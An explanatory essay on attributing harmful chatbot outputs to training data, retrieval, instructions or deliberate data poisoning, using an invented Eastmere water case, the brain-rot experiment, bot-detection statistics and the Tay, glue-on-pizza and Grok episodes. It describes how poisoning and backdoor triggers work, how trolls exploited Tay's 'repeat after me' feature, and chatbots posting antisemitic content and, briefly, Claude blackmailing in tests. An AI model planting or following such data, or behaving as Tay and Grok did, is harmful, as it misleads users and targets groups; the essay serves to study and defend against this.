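# Data attack or ordinary web text? Attributing unwanted behaviour in AI models

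## How web text reaches a model, and what attributing a harmful output involves

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this from a training corpus of trillions of words, most of them from the public web, where sincere opinion is mixed with jokes, advertising, mistakes and propaganda. When a chatbot built on such a model produces something false or harmful, its developer, its users and sometimes a government want to know where the statement came from and whether someone caused it on purpose. Attributing a model's behaviour means making a claim, supported by evidence, about what caused it and, if someone is blamed, who acted and why.

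An invented case illustrates most of the difficulty of attributing a harmful output. A woman in the town of Eastmere asks a chatbot whether her tap water is safe. The chatbot says it is unsafe and claims that the council has been covering up lead contamination since 2019. In fact, the water contains no lead and the council has not covered anything up.

The claim may have been in the pretraining text. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Or the problem may come from post-training, the later stages that turn the text predictor into an assistant. If graders preferred a confident warning to an admission of ignorance, the model may have learned to give such warnings.

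The developer's standing instructions are another possible source of an output. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes how every conversation begins with a fixed block of instructions, and the system adds the user's question to it. These instructions can supply facts as well as rules for how to behave. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison published a passage from the instructions for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 (Willison, 2026). In it, Anthropic tells the model about the suspension of two other Anthropic models that June, which happened after Claude Opus 5's training data ended. The facts in a correct answer about the suspension therefore don't come from pretraining.

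Many chatbots also use retrieval, which fetches web pages when a question comes in and adds them to the model's input, so a page published yesterday can affect today's answer without any change to the model. The woman may have supplied the idea herself by asking why the council was hiding the lead. Or perhaps nobody ever wrote the claim. Models produce fluent falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations, and a model trained on stories about lead in other towns could make up a similar one about Eastmere.

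### From web page to training text

Suppose the claim did come from pretraining, through a reader's comment on the local newspaper's online article about the waterworks. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds, first collects the comment. Some developers run their own crawlers, and many also use Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages. Its August 2026 crawl alone contains a reported 2.14 billion pages.

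The later steps are easiest to follow in *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released along with their training data. The institute began with 104 Common Crawl snapshots reaching to the end of 2024. Software removed the code from each page and kept the readable text. Rule-based filters then discarded pages from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, along with documents that were too short, too long, full of symbols, repetitive or not in English.

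The team then removed duplicates in three passes. The first deleted exact copies. The second removed near-copies, such as one article on several sites with different headers, keeping only the most recently crawled version. The third cut long passages that recurred across the corpus, keeping at least one occurrence of each. Finally, the team sorted the remaining documents into 480 bins by topic (24) and quality grade (20), and sampled the bins in different proportions, so that training repeats some good documents and leaves out many poor ones.

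| Stage in *Olmo 3* | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Starting collection | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based filtering | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final pretraining mix | 3.15 billion |

Web pages supplied 76% of the 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in that mix, and scientific papers and computer code made up most of the rest. Other teams order the processing steps differently. The pipeline in *CuraWeb* (2026) removes exact copies before most other filtering, which cut its collection from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

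These steps are meant to make training efficient, but they also destroy evidence. If three hundred websites carried the same story about Eastmere's water, an investigator would have reason to suspect a campaign, but after deduplication the corpus may hold only one copy. Where the copies differed slightly, the one kept is the one crawled last, which may not be the original. An investigator who finds the story in the training set may therefore have found a site that only reprinted it. Comments raise a further problem. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that current pipelines treat the page as one document and do not separate the article from the readers' comments beneath it.

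For most commercial models, an outsider cannot get even this far. The European Union's AI Act obliges developers to publish a summary of their training content, and according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the official template calls for a list of the websites that supplied the most data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, names Common Crawl, the company's own crawler, licensed datasets, user data and synthetic text. Under the heading for the most relevant domain names, it lists only kinds of site, such as "technical documentation" and "math sites". This is fairly typical. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker kept by the AI Accountability Lab, gives the summaries for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a D+ for usefulness. It also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which the lab could find none.

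Server logs help a little, because a site owner can use them to see which crawlers have visited. OpenAI uses different names for the crawler that gathers possible training text, the one that feeds its search feature and the agent that opens a page live for a user. But a visit from the training crawler does not prove that the page survived filtering. The names also don't fully separate the routes, because OpenAI may use a single crawl for both training and search if a site allows both crawlers. The same comment could then reach the woman in Eastmere through pretraining, retrieval or both.

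### What makes a text an attack

A data attack, which the security literature usually calls data poisoning, is an attempt to change how a model behaves by placing or altering text or images that it trains on. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise defines poisoning as an adversary's intentional manipulation of training data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) uses intention to separate poisoning from model collapse, the decline in quality that can occur when models train on other models' output. Bad data produces bad output in both cases, but collapse generally comes from drift in the data and doesn't require an adversary.

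Some definitions also require that the attacker wants to make the model worse, which seems too narrow. Graf and colleagues consider both attackers who want to spoil a model and those who want to use it to promote particular claims or recommendations to its users. A model that has learned to favour one carmaker, for example, may still be excellent at everything else.

Defining an attack by its aim excludes much harmful text. A ministry that publishes a false story to sway voters is spreading propaganda, but if a crawler later collects the story, the ministry did not intend its effect on a model. The same is true of a forum prank, an honest mistake in a local newspaper, and a junk page built to rank highly in search results. All of these belong to corpus composition, the mix of sources, authors, topics and views in a training dataset, regardless of who wrote them or why.

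The line between a data attack and ordinary web text is not perfectly clear. In 2025 Common Crawl's blog advised businesses to make sure their content appears in AI training datasets, so that customers who rely on chatbots can still find them. A shop that rewrites its product pages on this advice is trying to change what models say, which literally meets the definition of an attack, though few people would call it one. People usually use the word for deception, such as a false claim, a disguised author or text placed on somebody else's site. Anyone who alleges an attack on a model ought to specify which of these occurred.

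A writer's aim is also hard to infer from a web page. Suppose a retired plumber in Eastmere believes a rumour and puts up a page with one sentence: "The council has known about the lead since 2019 and is keeping quiet." A week later a contractor, whose client wants chatbots to discredit the council, puts up a page with exactly the same sentence. Only the contractor has carried out a data attack. Yet every text filter would treat the two pages alike, and training on either would change the model in the same way. Exact deduplication would delete one of them regardless of who wrote it. No study of the text or the model could reveal the difference, because it lies in what the two men were trying to do.

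Real attacks are seldom disguised that perfectly, but they can come close. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) observes that poisoned data is hard to tell from a noisy corpus or from training that went badly. Graf and colleagues found in simulations that planted comments pass a standard set of filters nearly as often as ordinary ones, which is unsurprising because nobody designed those filters to detect attacks.

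An attacker may plant text to create a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so routine testing is likely to miss the problem. Some of this text is easy to recognise, because there are few innocent reasons for a page to repeatedly pair a meaningless string of letters with gibberish. But according to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), triggers can also be whole sentences, a style of writing or a visual pattern too faint for people to notice.

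### Four questions

An investigation of the Eastmere answer has to deal with four separate matters:

1. By what route did the behaviour arise?
2. Which documents contributed to it?
3. Would it have occurred without them?
4. Who wrote them, and for what purpose?

The route is often the easiest part to establish, provided the investigator controls what goes into the model. She can repeat the question with web search switched off, with neutral wording or without the standing instructions, and see whether the claim about lead disappears. Asking the chatbot where it got the idea is much less reliable. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, gave eleven leading models questions together with a user's suggested answer, then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion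 was present, but at most once in the four repeats. Nine of the models acknowledged influential suggestions in only 1 to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71%, but it also credited the suggestion in 65% of cases where it had made no difference.

Finding the pretraining documents that contributed to an output is much harder than finding the part of the input that did, because removing a document means training the model again, while removing something from the input takes seconds. The influence of a training example is how much a model's output would change if that example had been left out of training. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls this the gold standard and notes that measuring it exactly is infeasible, since each example would need its own training run. Researchers therefore estimate it, most commonly with influence functions,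 which roughly measure whether a small extra step of training on the document would also have made the output more likely.

Influence estimates are useful but imprecise. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that carried a certain fact or grammatical pattern, so they knew where the knowledge had come from. They then checked whether the examples with high influence scores were those sentences. On average, the high-scoring examples were relevant, though they did not always contain the fact or pattern itself. A high score is therefore a reason to read a document, but it does not prove that the model learned the claim from it.

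Even an exact measurement of a single page's effect could mislead. If forty pages make the same claim about Eastmere, leaving out any one of them may change nothing, so each page will appear harmless even though the forty together produced the answer. Sindlinger and colleagues list such missed group effects among the known weaknesses of the approach, and *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that redundant documents lower the accuracy of attribution methods. Both ordinary gossip and a campaign that publishes many versions of one story create this redundancy.

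The direct way to test whether the behaviour would have occurred without the documents is therefore to remove the whole group, retrain the model and check again. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment on memorisation. A memorisation test gives a model the start of a text and treats a correct completion as a sign that the model was trained on it. The researchers collected 50-token passages whose second half a model could supply word for word, deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete up to 40% of the deleted passages. The researchers checked a random sample of these and found that the training data still contained near-duplicates of every one. When they used a far stricter filter, which also removed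 anything sharing five consecutive tokens with a passage, the retrained model could still complete about 1% of the passages, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

If the Eastmere chatbot can finish the plumber's sentence, its training data probably contained that sentence or something very close to it. This does not show which copy it was trained on, or that the sentence caused the answer about tap water. If the chatbot can't finish the sentence, that is only weak evidence that the sentence was absent, since a model can learn a claim without being able to recite any page that made it. Liu and colleagues also built training sets that taught models to reproduce a chosen text even though no long stretch of it appeared in the data, and an attacker could use the same method to defeat a search for the planted wording.

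Examining the model cannot show who wrote a text or why. Even a perfect account of which documents influenced the output would not distinguish the plumber from the contractor. Evidence of authorship and purpose comes from ordinary investigation, which looks at account registrations, payments, posting times, leaked instructions, and identical wording on sites with a common owner.

How much an investigation needs to establish depends on what the developer plans to do. If the model retrieved the false claim from a web page, the developer can block that page the same day, and if the claim came from the standing instructions, someone can delete the line. Filtering the next training corpus requires knowing which documents contributed, but rarely why people wrote them, because a false claim about lead is worth removing whether it began as a lie or a rumour. A security team does need to know the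 writer's purpose, because an attacker may still be posting and may have planted triggers that nobody has tested for, while searching for accomplices of someone who was simply mistaken wastes time.

Retraining makes sense only if removing the documents would also remove the behaviour, and a mistaken decision to retrain can waste a lot of computing. In *Olmo 3*, developing the base model, which includes pretraining, took more than 90% of the project's computing. Public blame requires the most evidence. Anyone who accuses a company or a government of attacking a model has to show that the answer came through training, that the accused party's text made the difference, and that the party published the text in order to change models. Evidence that a state published a false story and that a chatbot later repeated it does not establish any of these points.

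## Trolls, advertising and propaganda in ordinary social-media data

Some developers collect social-media posts directly. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes an open corpus with 377 million documents from Reddit, which the Allen Institute for AI released before the one used to train Olmo 3. The Reddit posts make up 8.6% of the corpus's documents but only 2.9% of its tokens, because they are on average much shorter than web pages. The Pile, an older open corpus, relied more on this kind of material. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, calculate that social and other user-written text makes up about 17% of it.

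The institute's newer corpora have no separate social-media component. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists seven sources for the pretraining of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, and *SwaFlow* (2026) gives a similar list for Olmo 3's corpus. Both consist of web pages, academic papers, mathematics, code and encyclopedia articles. But the web pages still contain social-media posts and comments, because news stories quote tweets, blogs reprint Reddit threads and readers comment under articles. Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from a recent Common Crawl release. Most comments survived conversion to plain text, but automatically placed adverts did not.

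Some sites also sell access. Google reportedly pays $60 million a year to use Reddit's API, which lets software request posts in bulk (Fortune, 2024). In July 2024 Willison noted signs that Reddit was showing Google different crawling rules from everyone else. One company's corpus may therefore include a thread that another's lacks, and an outsider can't use a public crawl to determine whether a particular company's corpus includes it.

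When a social-media post is quoted elsewhere, the quotation usually leaves out the replies that explain the joke, the author's other posts and the date the account was created. An investigator who finds the quoted post in a corpus therefore has much less context for interpreting it than someone who read it on Reddit.

### Seven posts about the same tap water

Suppose that seven people post about the water in Eastmere, which is in fact clean.

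| Kind of post | What appears online | What the writer wants |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere view | A resident says the water tastes of metal and she no longer trusts the council | To warn her neighbours |
| Joke | "I drink Eastmere tap water for the iron. The lead is a bonus." | A laugh |
| Trolling | A stranger says parents who use the tap deserve sick children | To make people angry |
| Paid promotion | A man recommends a water filter and does not mention that its maker pays him | To sell filters |
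| Coordinated propaganda | Forty accounts run from one office accuse the council of hiding lead | To swing the local election |
| Sincere user repeating propaganda | A grandfather shares one of the forty posts because he believes it | To warn his family |
| Text written for AI systems | A contractor's page asks "Is Eastmere water safe?" and answers "No" two hundred times | To change what chatbots say |

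Only the contractor is carrying out a data attack, because the other six are writing for people.

Real posts don't come labelled with a motive, and several motives can apply at once. In early 2024, days after news of Google's deal with Reddit, PhoneArena's *Redditors start to post gibberish to confuse the AI* reported that users had begun posting nonsense to spoil a model. That aim makes the posts an attack, but they were also a protest about money and presumably a joke. The technology news site 404 Media has reported that people use AI to promote products on Reddit and so influence Google's results. A marketer who does this is trying to influence shoppers and a search engine, and perhaps by now chatbots too.

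Even careful writing can blur the difference between targeting a model and targeting people. Sadeddine and colleagues distinguish naturally bad training data from data that someone has purposefully poisoned, but they discuss both kinds of target under poisoning. Their first case is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which trolls deliberately led to post offensive tweets in 2016. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. Their second is troll farms, organisations whose false content reaches millions of people a month and may have been written only for those people.

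The grandfather's post causes a different problem because it is identical to the one he copied. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) examined chains of retweets that included both coordinated and ordinary accounts. Links between the two groups levelled off at about half of all links in a chain, however many coordinated accounts it contained. Deleting the coordinated accounts would leave much of their message in place, shared by people who meant it. Propaganda also moves between websites, and most of the training text that matches Chinese state media comes from outside known government and news domains.

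### Glue on pizza

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, short AI-written answers above its search results, to everyone in the United States. One answer about cheese sliding off pizza advised mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce. *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith*, an article in 404 Media, traced the advice to a post by the Reddit user Fucksmith from 11 years earlier. The article connected the answer to Google's deal with Reddit and described the AI as "poisoned" by random posts.

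The deal probably had little to do with the glue advice. Google explained in *AI Overviews* that the feature is tied to its search rankings and shows only information that top web results support. A search engine can find an old public comment without a licence. Google had an interest in defending its model, but what happened next fits its account. Roytburg (2024) reported in *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* that the glue advice returned in June, this time citing a Business Insider article about the original blunder. That article was only weeks old, so it is far more likely to have reached the answer through search than through training.

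The comment was posted in 2013, so it cannot have been an attack on AI Overviews, which appeared in 2024. It is less clear whether it was a joke or trolling, and Google spoke of "sarcastic or troll-y content". The case is hard because the comment looks like an ordinary cooking tip, with a quantity, a reason and even a note that the glue should be non-toxic. It contains no abuse, product name or politics, and one person posted it once, so nothing about it would trigger a filter for toxicity, advertising or coordination.

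The June answer is harder still, because the Business Insider article was presumably accurate about what Google's AI had said and yet supplied the same bad advice. Deleting the Reddit comment would no longer have helped, because each news story about the mistake was another page that mentioned the glue. 9to5Google reported that Google seemed to have switched off the answer again soon afterwards. A training corpus that excluded Reddit would still include the news coverage, which could repeat the joke.

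AI Overviews also recommended eating rocks. Google attributed this to a data void, meaning that little reliable material existed on how many rocks to eat. One of the few websites that addressed the question belonged to a maker of geological software, which had republished a satirical piece, apparently from the Onion. The Onion's name identifies its articles as satire, but on the software company's site this one looked like expert advice.

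Roytburg compares this to the "Google bombing" of the 2000s, when pranksters linked the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's official biography until it became the top result for that phrase. The outcome was similar, but unlike the man who posted about glue, the pranksters were working together to change what Google displayed. Google said that many of the most alarming screenshots in circulation were fake, including those showing advice about smoking in pregnancy. It is therefore worth confirming that a system gave a harmful answer before trying to trace the answer's source.

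### The "brain rot" experiment

The glue advice came through a search and seems to have left the model itself unchanged. Xing and colleagues tested whether ordinary posts can damage a model during training. They sorted English-language posts from X, formerly Twitter, into junk and control sets in two separate ways.

The first way of separating junk posts from control posts used popularity and length. Junk posts were at most about 30 tokens long and had a popularity count above 500, based on reactions such as likes and reposts. Control posts were longer than 100 tokens and had not gone viral. The second used quality. A GPT model labelled a post as junk if it contained, for example, conspiracy theories, clickbait, promotional spam or boasts about an enviable lifestyle. Control posts were those it classified as accurate, thoughtful or educational. Three researchers labelled a sample by hand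 to check the model's labels.

Each set contained 1.22 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with the 5.9 trillion in Olmo 3's pretraining mix. The team trained copies of each of four existing models on junk, control posts or a mixture, going through the data three times. They then gave every copy a short round of instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests.

The table gives results for the popularity-and-length version. The science score is the percentage of hard school-level questions the model answers correctly when told to think step by step. The long-text score covers tasks such as finding particular values in a long document. For harm risk, GPT-4o rated how far the model complied with dangerous requests, so a higher number is worse.

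| Model | Science: control → junk | Long text: control → junk | Harm risk: control → junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.1 → 57.2 | 89.7 → 71.0 | 68.0 → 88.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.0 → 83.5 | 92.9 → 88.6 | 43.2 → 44.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 38.1 → 31.4 | 67.8 → 47.6 | 71.2 → 88.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 90.3 → 86.4 | 94.1 → 93.3 | 39.0 → 46.4 |

All twelve comparisons go in the same direction, but the effects vary greatly in size. Llama's results, which Xing and colleagues emphasise, are much worse than those of the two larger Qwen models. The quality-based version did less damage, lowering Llama's science score from 76.6 to 67.7 and hardly changing its harm risk. So short, popular posts were worse for Llama than posts that another model had judged bad.

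When the junk-trained Llama got a science question wrong, it had usually answered without any reasoning. Training on short posts may have taught it to be brief, but that explains only part of the problem. A model trained on posts chosen only for being short got 65.7% of the questions right, and 30% of its errors were answers with no reasoning. A model trained on posts that were both short and popular got 57.3% right, and 75% of its errors were answers with no reasoning.

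The study also gave the models a personality test of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. Llama's psychopathy score was 75.7 after training on junk posts and 39.7 after training on control posts. But it was only 2.2 before either kind of training, so the supposedly healthy control posts also raised it a great deal. In Qwen 2.5 7B the score went from 0.3 to 1.1. I would not put much weight on this part of the study.

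Later training repaired some of the damage. The team gave the junk-trained Llama up to 50,000 instruction-tuning examples, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, and separately tried up to 2.4 million tokens of clean web text. Instruction tuning worked better, but the best repaired model was still 17.3 points below the original on science, 9 points below on long text and 17.4 points worse on harm risk. Repair recovered more than half of the loss on long text but less than 3 of the 20 points lost on science. Asking the damaged model to criticise and rewrite its own answers produced more errors. After six rounds of critiques from GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, it skipped reasoning about as rarely as the original, though GPT-4o-mini was supplying some of the reasoning.

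The control posts were the opposite of the junk, which could exaggerate the difference. In the latest version of the study, from October 2026, Xing and colleagues added two comparisons for Llama, one using randomly chosen tweets and the other using C4, a cleaned collection of web pages.

| Llama's extra training text | Science | Long text | Harm risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
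| C4 web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Longer tweets that had not gone viral | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

On science questions, random tweets did no more harm than clean web pages from C4, so a good part of the loss comes from giving a finished model more training of almost any kind. On long text, the random tweets did about three-quarters as much damage as the junk, while C4 did little. Tweets in general seem to harm that skill, even when nobody has picked out the worst ones.

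The training conditions were also harsh. In the headline results, the extra training text was all junk, whereas a normal corpus would dilute it. When junk made up 20% of the mixture, Llama scored 71.2 on science and 89.7 on long text, almost the same as with no junk. Using a learning rate ten times smaller, so each training step changed the model less, also removed most of the damage. Xing and colleagues say they were not simulating pretraining from scratch. The results apply better to a developer who updates a finished model with a batch of new posts.

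The four models in the main comparison are small by current standards. A 70-billion-parameter Llama lost 5 points on the hard science questions, which it answered here without step-by-step reasoning. But that test compared it only with the same model before further training, so some of the loss may be an effect of further training on any data. The team did not sort posts by topic, so the experiment can't show whether conspiracy theories or political propaganda do more harm than celebrity gossip.

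I think the experiment shows that posts nobody aimed at a model can make it measurably worse, at least when they dominate an update. The rise in harm risk matters most for attribution, because a security team whose model becomes more willing to help with dangerous requests after an update could mistake the change for sabotage. Even C4 raised Llama's harm risk by 14 points, and as Xing and colleagues note, earlier research had already found that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training.

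### How much of it is fake?

Estimates of inauthentic activity differ widely. While Elon Musk was buying Twitter in 2022, the company put false and spam accounts at under 5% of its daily users, and Musk suggested the true figure might be 20% or more. Twitter could check private information about its accounts, but outside researchers have to infer automation from public behaviour, and some data that looks relevant measures something else. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026), for example, studies people's searches on Botometer, a tool that scores how automated an account appears. Those searches reflect how suspicious people are, which may change even if the number of bots does not.

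Estimates also depend on whether a survey counts accounts, posts or tokens. In the tweets that Xing and colleagues collected, posts of 30 tokens or fewer made up 51% of posts but only 27% of tokens. Similarly, a small group of busy bots can be a negligible share of a site's accounts but produce a large share of its text. Bots and coordinated accounts also differ, since people can run a campaign by hand and many automated accounts only post weather updates. Hidden advertising may be the hardest to count, because the post doesn't mention the payment that would identify it as an advert, so a survey can count only the adverts that somebody recognised.

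For toxic text, scores from automatic classifiers are at least available. On a scale from 0 to 1, Xing and colleagues found an average toxicity of 0.052 in short, popular tweets and 0.031 in longer tweets that had not gone viral. These are average scores, so they don't mean that 5% or 3% of the tweets were toxic. That percentage would depend on the score chosen as the cut-off for calling a tweet toxic.

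None of these numbers applies to a training corpus. Xing and colleagues point out that the share of social-media text in a corpus depends on what a team crawled, filtered, deduplicated and sampled, and developers seldom disclose their data mixtures. Without knowing that share, nobody can say what fraction of a commercial model's training text came from bots or paid accounts.

### Detecting coordinated accounts

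Investigators usually look for behaviour that independent people would be unlikely to have in common. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) describes political accounts that posted identical content within five minutes of one another and linked to the same website. In one group of 68 accounts, 21 had names consisting of "user" and a long number. Any one of these signs could have an innocent explanation, but together they make a common operator very likely.

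The method depends on comparing accounts. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) studied 1,140 coordinated bots and 1,140 genuine users. The bots followed and promoted one another, but each could pass for normal on its own. Their patterns of action, such as posting and replying, were much like those of the humans. They differed more clearly in content, which they tended to change more than the humans did. This makes them harder to detect by searching for repeated text, because an operator with a language model can have every account say the same thing in different words.

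Copied text also appears where there may be no campaign. In the brain-rot experiment, 14% of the longer tweets that had not gone viral were exact duplicates, compared with 5% of the short, popular ones. People paste petitions, song lyrics and appeals for lost dogs. Timing is similarly unreliable as evidence, because thousands of strangers will post about a goal or an earthquake within the same minute, and sincere activists may agree to post at noon.

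Lists of accounts that platforms have taken down give researchers firmer evidence. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) describes election studies that combined tweets and account details with a list of accounts linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American personas. But such lists include only the operations that a platform caught and chose to disclose. A detector built on them will be good at finding similar operations but may miss a group that works differently. Campaigns can also recruit influencers, whose accounts, followers and posting habits are real.

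Even a good detector can flag more innocent accounts than coordinated ones when coordinated accounts are rare. Suppose 500 of a site's 10,000 accounts (5%) are coordinated, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the other accounts. It flags 450 coordinated accounts and 950 innocent ones, so only about 32% of the 1,400 flagged accounts are coordinated. In general, if *p* is the share of accounts that are coordinated, *c* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of other accounts that it wrongly flags, the share of flagged accounts that are coordinated is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

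A test on equal numbers of coordinated and innocent accounts hides this problem. With 5,000 of each, the same detector would flag 4,500 coordinated accounts and 500 innocent ones, so 90% of its flags would be correct. If only 1% of the accounts on a real site were coordinated, about 8% of its flags would be correct. Anyone who quotes a detector's accuracy therefore ought to say what mixture of accounts it was tested on.

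Requiring a second sign of coordination helps. If another detector with the same error rates were applied to the 1,400 flagged accounts, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, it would keep 405 coordinated accounts and 95 innocent ones, so 81% of the remaining accounts would be coordinated. However, the two detectors together would miss 95 of the original 500 coordinated accounts. In practice, their mistakes would probably be related. Football fans who post at the same moment often post the same words, so a detector based on timing and one based on copied text would both flag them.

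Someone who has only the training corpus cannot use most of these methods. By then a page is plain text, which may have lost the account names and posting times and never included the follower network. Deduplication will also have removed many of the copies. Detection therefore has to happen on the platform or soon after collection.

### What a filter throws away

A developer who can't reliably identify trolls may decide to remove unpleasant text instead. For *Dolma*, Soldaini and colleagues trained two classifiers on a public dataset of toxic comments, one to detect hate and one to detect sexual or otherwise unsuitable material. They then removed every web-page sentence that scored above a threshold. A small test model trained on the filtered text did better on a standard benchmark than one trained on unfiltered text.

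The same paper describes several drawbacks of filtering out toxic text. Toxicity has no single definition, and annotators' own beliefs affect what they label as toxic. Existing detectors also discriminate against minority groups. If a filter treats a group's everyday speech as abuse, the model learns less about how those people talk and what they think. Deleting single sentences can also distort what remains. When a woman quotes an insult to object to it, the filter may delete the insult but keep her objection, so that it is no longer clear what she was objecting to.

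Negative sentiment is an even worse guide to bad faith. Xing and colleagues found that the tweets GPT had rated as high quality were on average more negative than the junk, because they included long political commentary. A filter that removed negative tweets would have cut more of the serious argument than of the clickbait.

In Eastmere, a toxicity filter would probably catch the stranger's comment that parents deserve sick children. It would miss the friendly, helpful paid recommendation for a water filter, and most of the posts from the forty accounts, whose operator has good reason to sound like a concerned neighbour. It might well remove the posts of the resident who swears at the council. Losing those matters little here, because the water is clean and she is wrong. But if the pipes were leaching lead, angry residents would probably be the first to write about it, long before any official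 report, and a model trained without their posts would have only the council's assurances to learn from.

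## Developers' own explanations: an attack, an instruction or the training text

When a chatbot misbehaves in public, the first detailed explanation usually comes from the company that made it. The company has the conversation logs, the exact instructions and the training data, and can rerun the system with one part changed, but it also has a reputation to protect. Microsoft blamed an attack by users for the behaviour of its chatbot Tay in 2016. In 2025, xAI blamed a few lines of instructions for Grok's antisemitic posts. In 2026, Anthropic blamed internet text about evil AI for blackmail by Claude in tests.

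### Tay: echoed or learned?

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 as a chatbot that talked like a 19-year-old American. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, the company suspended Tay's Twitter account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets. Some of the tweets praised Hitler or denied the Holocaust.

Microsoft gave two explanations in two days for the behaviour of its chatbot Tay. On Thursday it said, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (Ingram, 2016). On Friday Peter Lee of Microsoft described a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" that had exploited a vulnerability. Lee took responsibility for failing to foresee the attack, but PCWorld noted that he did not explain how it worked.

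The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructed the day from tweets and from threads on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan. The first thread about Tay opened at 11:00, and for almost six hours users provoked the bot more or less at random. At about 16:50 someone noticed that Tay would post any text that followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later a user posted instructions and a demonstration on /pol/.

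A bot that repeats a user's phrase on command isn't learning from it, so its later replies stay the same. This is misuse of a feature, not a data attack, because the model's training data hasn't changed. The blogger first wrote that Tay had absorbed the repeated phrases and reused them with other people, but withdrew the claim after searching for examples and finding none.

The echo explanation fits some tweets less well. Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025) describes a user who told Tay that Jews had probably carried out the 9/11 attacks, and Tay soon stated this as fact. Tay may have learned the claim or copied it from an ongoing conversation. In another exchange, Tay linked the comedian Ricky Gervais with Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism without anyone first typing "repeat after me". The blogger thought this was an ordinary garbled sentence from a program drawing on a large body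 of text, in which case the source material may have been there before launch. Programmers had apparently written other replies by hand, since Tay gave almost identical answers about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in video games.

To tell whether Tay was learning or echoing, one could take a phrase that users fed it in the afternoon and search for it in later replies to people who had not mentioned it. If the phrase appeared there but not in the morning's replies, Tay had probably learned it. Microsoft could run that search on its logs. Outsiders mostly had screenshots, many of them from the trolls, who had a motive to crop out the prompt. The same blog quotes a programmer whose own chatbot turned racist a day or two after launch. The programmer used the logs to trace the change to a single abusive user.

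The evidence about users' intentions is unusually good. The /pol/ threads show people trying to make Tay say vile things and sharing a method for doing so. They do not show anyone trying to change what Tay said to other people, which a data attack would require.

The security literature nevertheless treats Tay as a case of poisoning. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, says Tay made offensive comments "after being poisoned". The *Case Studies Page* of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of such attacks, includes an entry called "Tay Poisoning". According to the entry, users coordinated to exploit Tay's use of conversations as training data. One of its two sources is the Microsoft post that did not explain the method. Microsoft helped to write the catalogue and drew on its experience with Tay, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats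 to Machine Learning Systems*. The entry may therefore rest on inside knowledge, but it contains no data that an outsider could check.

### Grok: three lines of instructions

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies publicly when X users tag it in a post. Over a weekend in early July 2025, xAI changed Grok's published instructions, telling it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. On Tuesday 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and repeatedly posted antisemitic stereotypes.

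*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) traces the episode to a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg, which had insulted children killed in a flood in Texas. Grok posted that a person in a video screenshot was the account's owner. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) found what appears to be the same video, posted on TikTok four years earlier. Grok then commented on the surname with the phrase "every damn time", an antisemitic meme. Andrew Torba, founder of the far-right platform Gab, posted about this with delight. A user asked beneath his post which 20th-century figure would best deal with the problem, and Grok named Hitler. CBS News reported that Grok posted several times that it had identified the wrong person, and then continued to post antisemitic comments.

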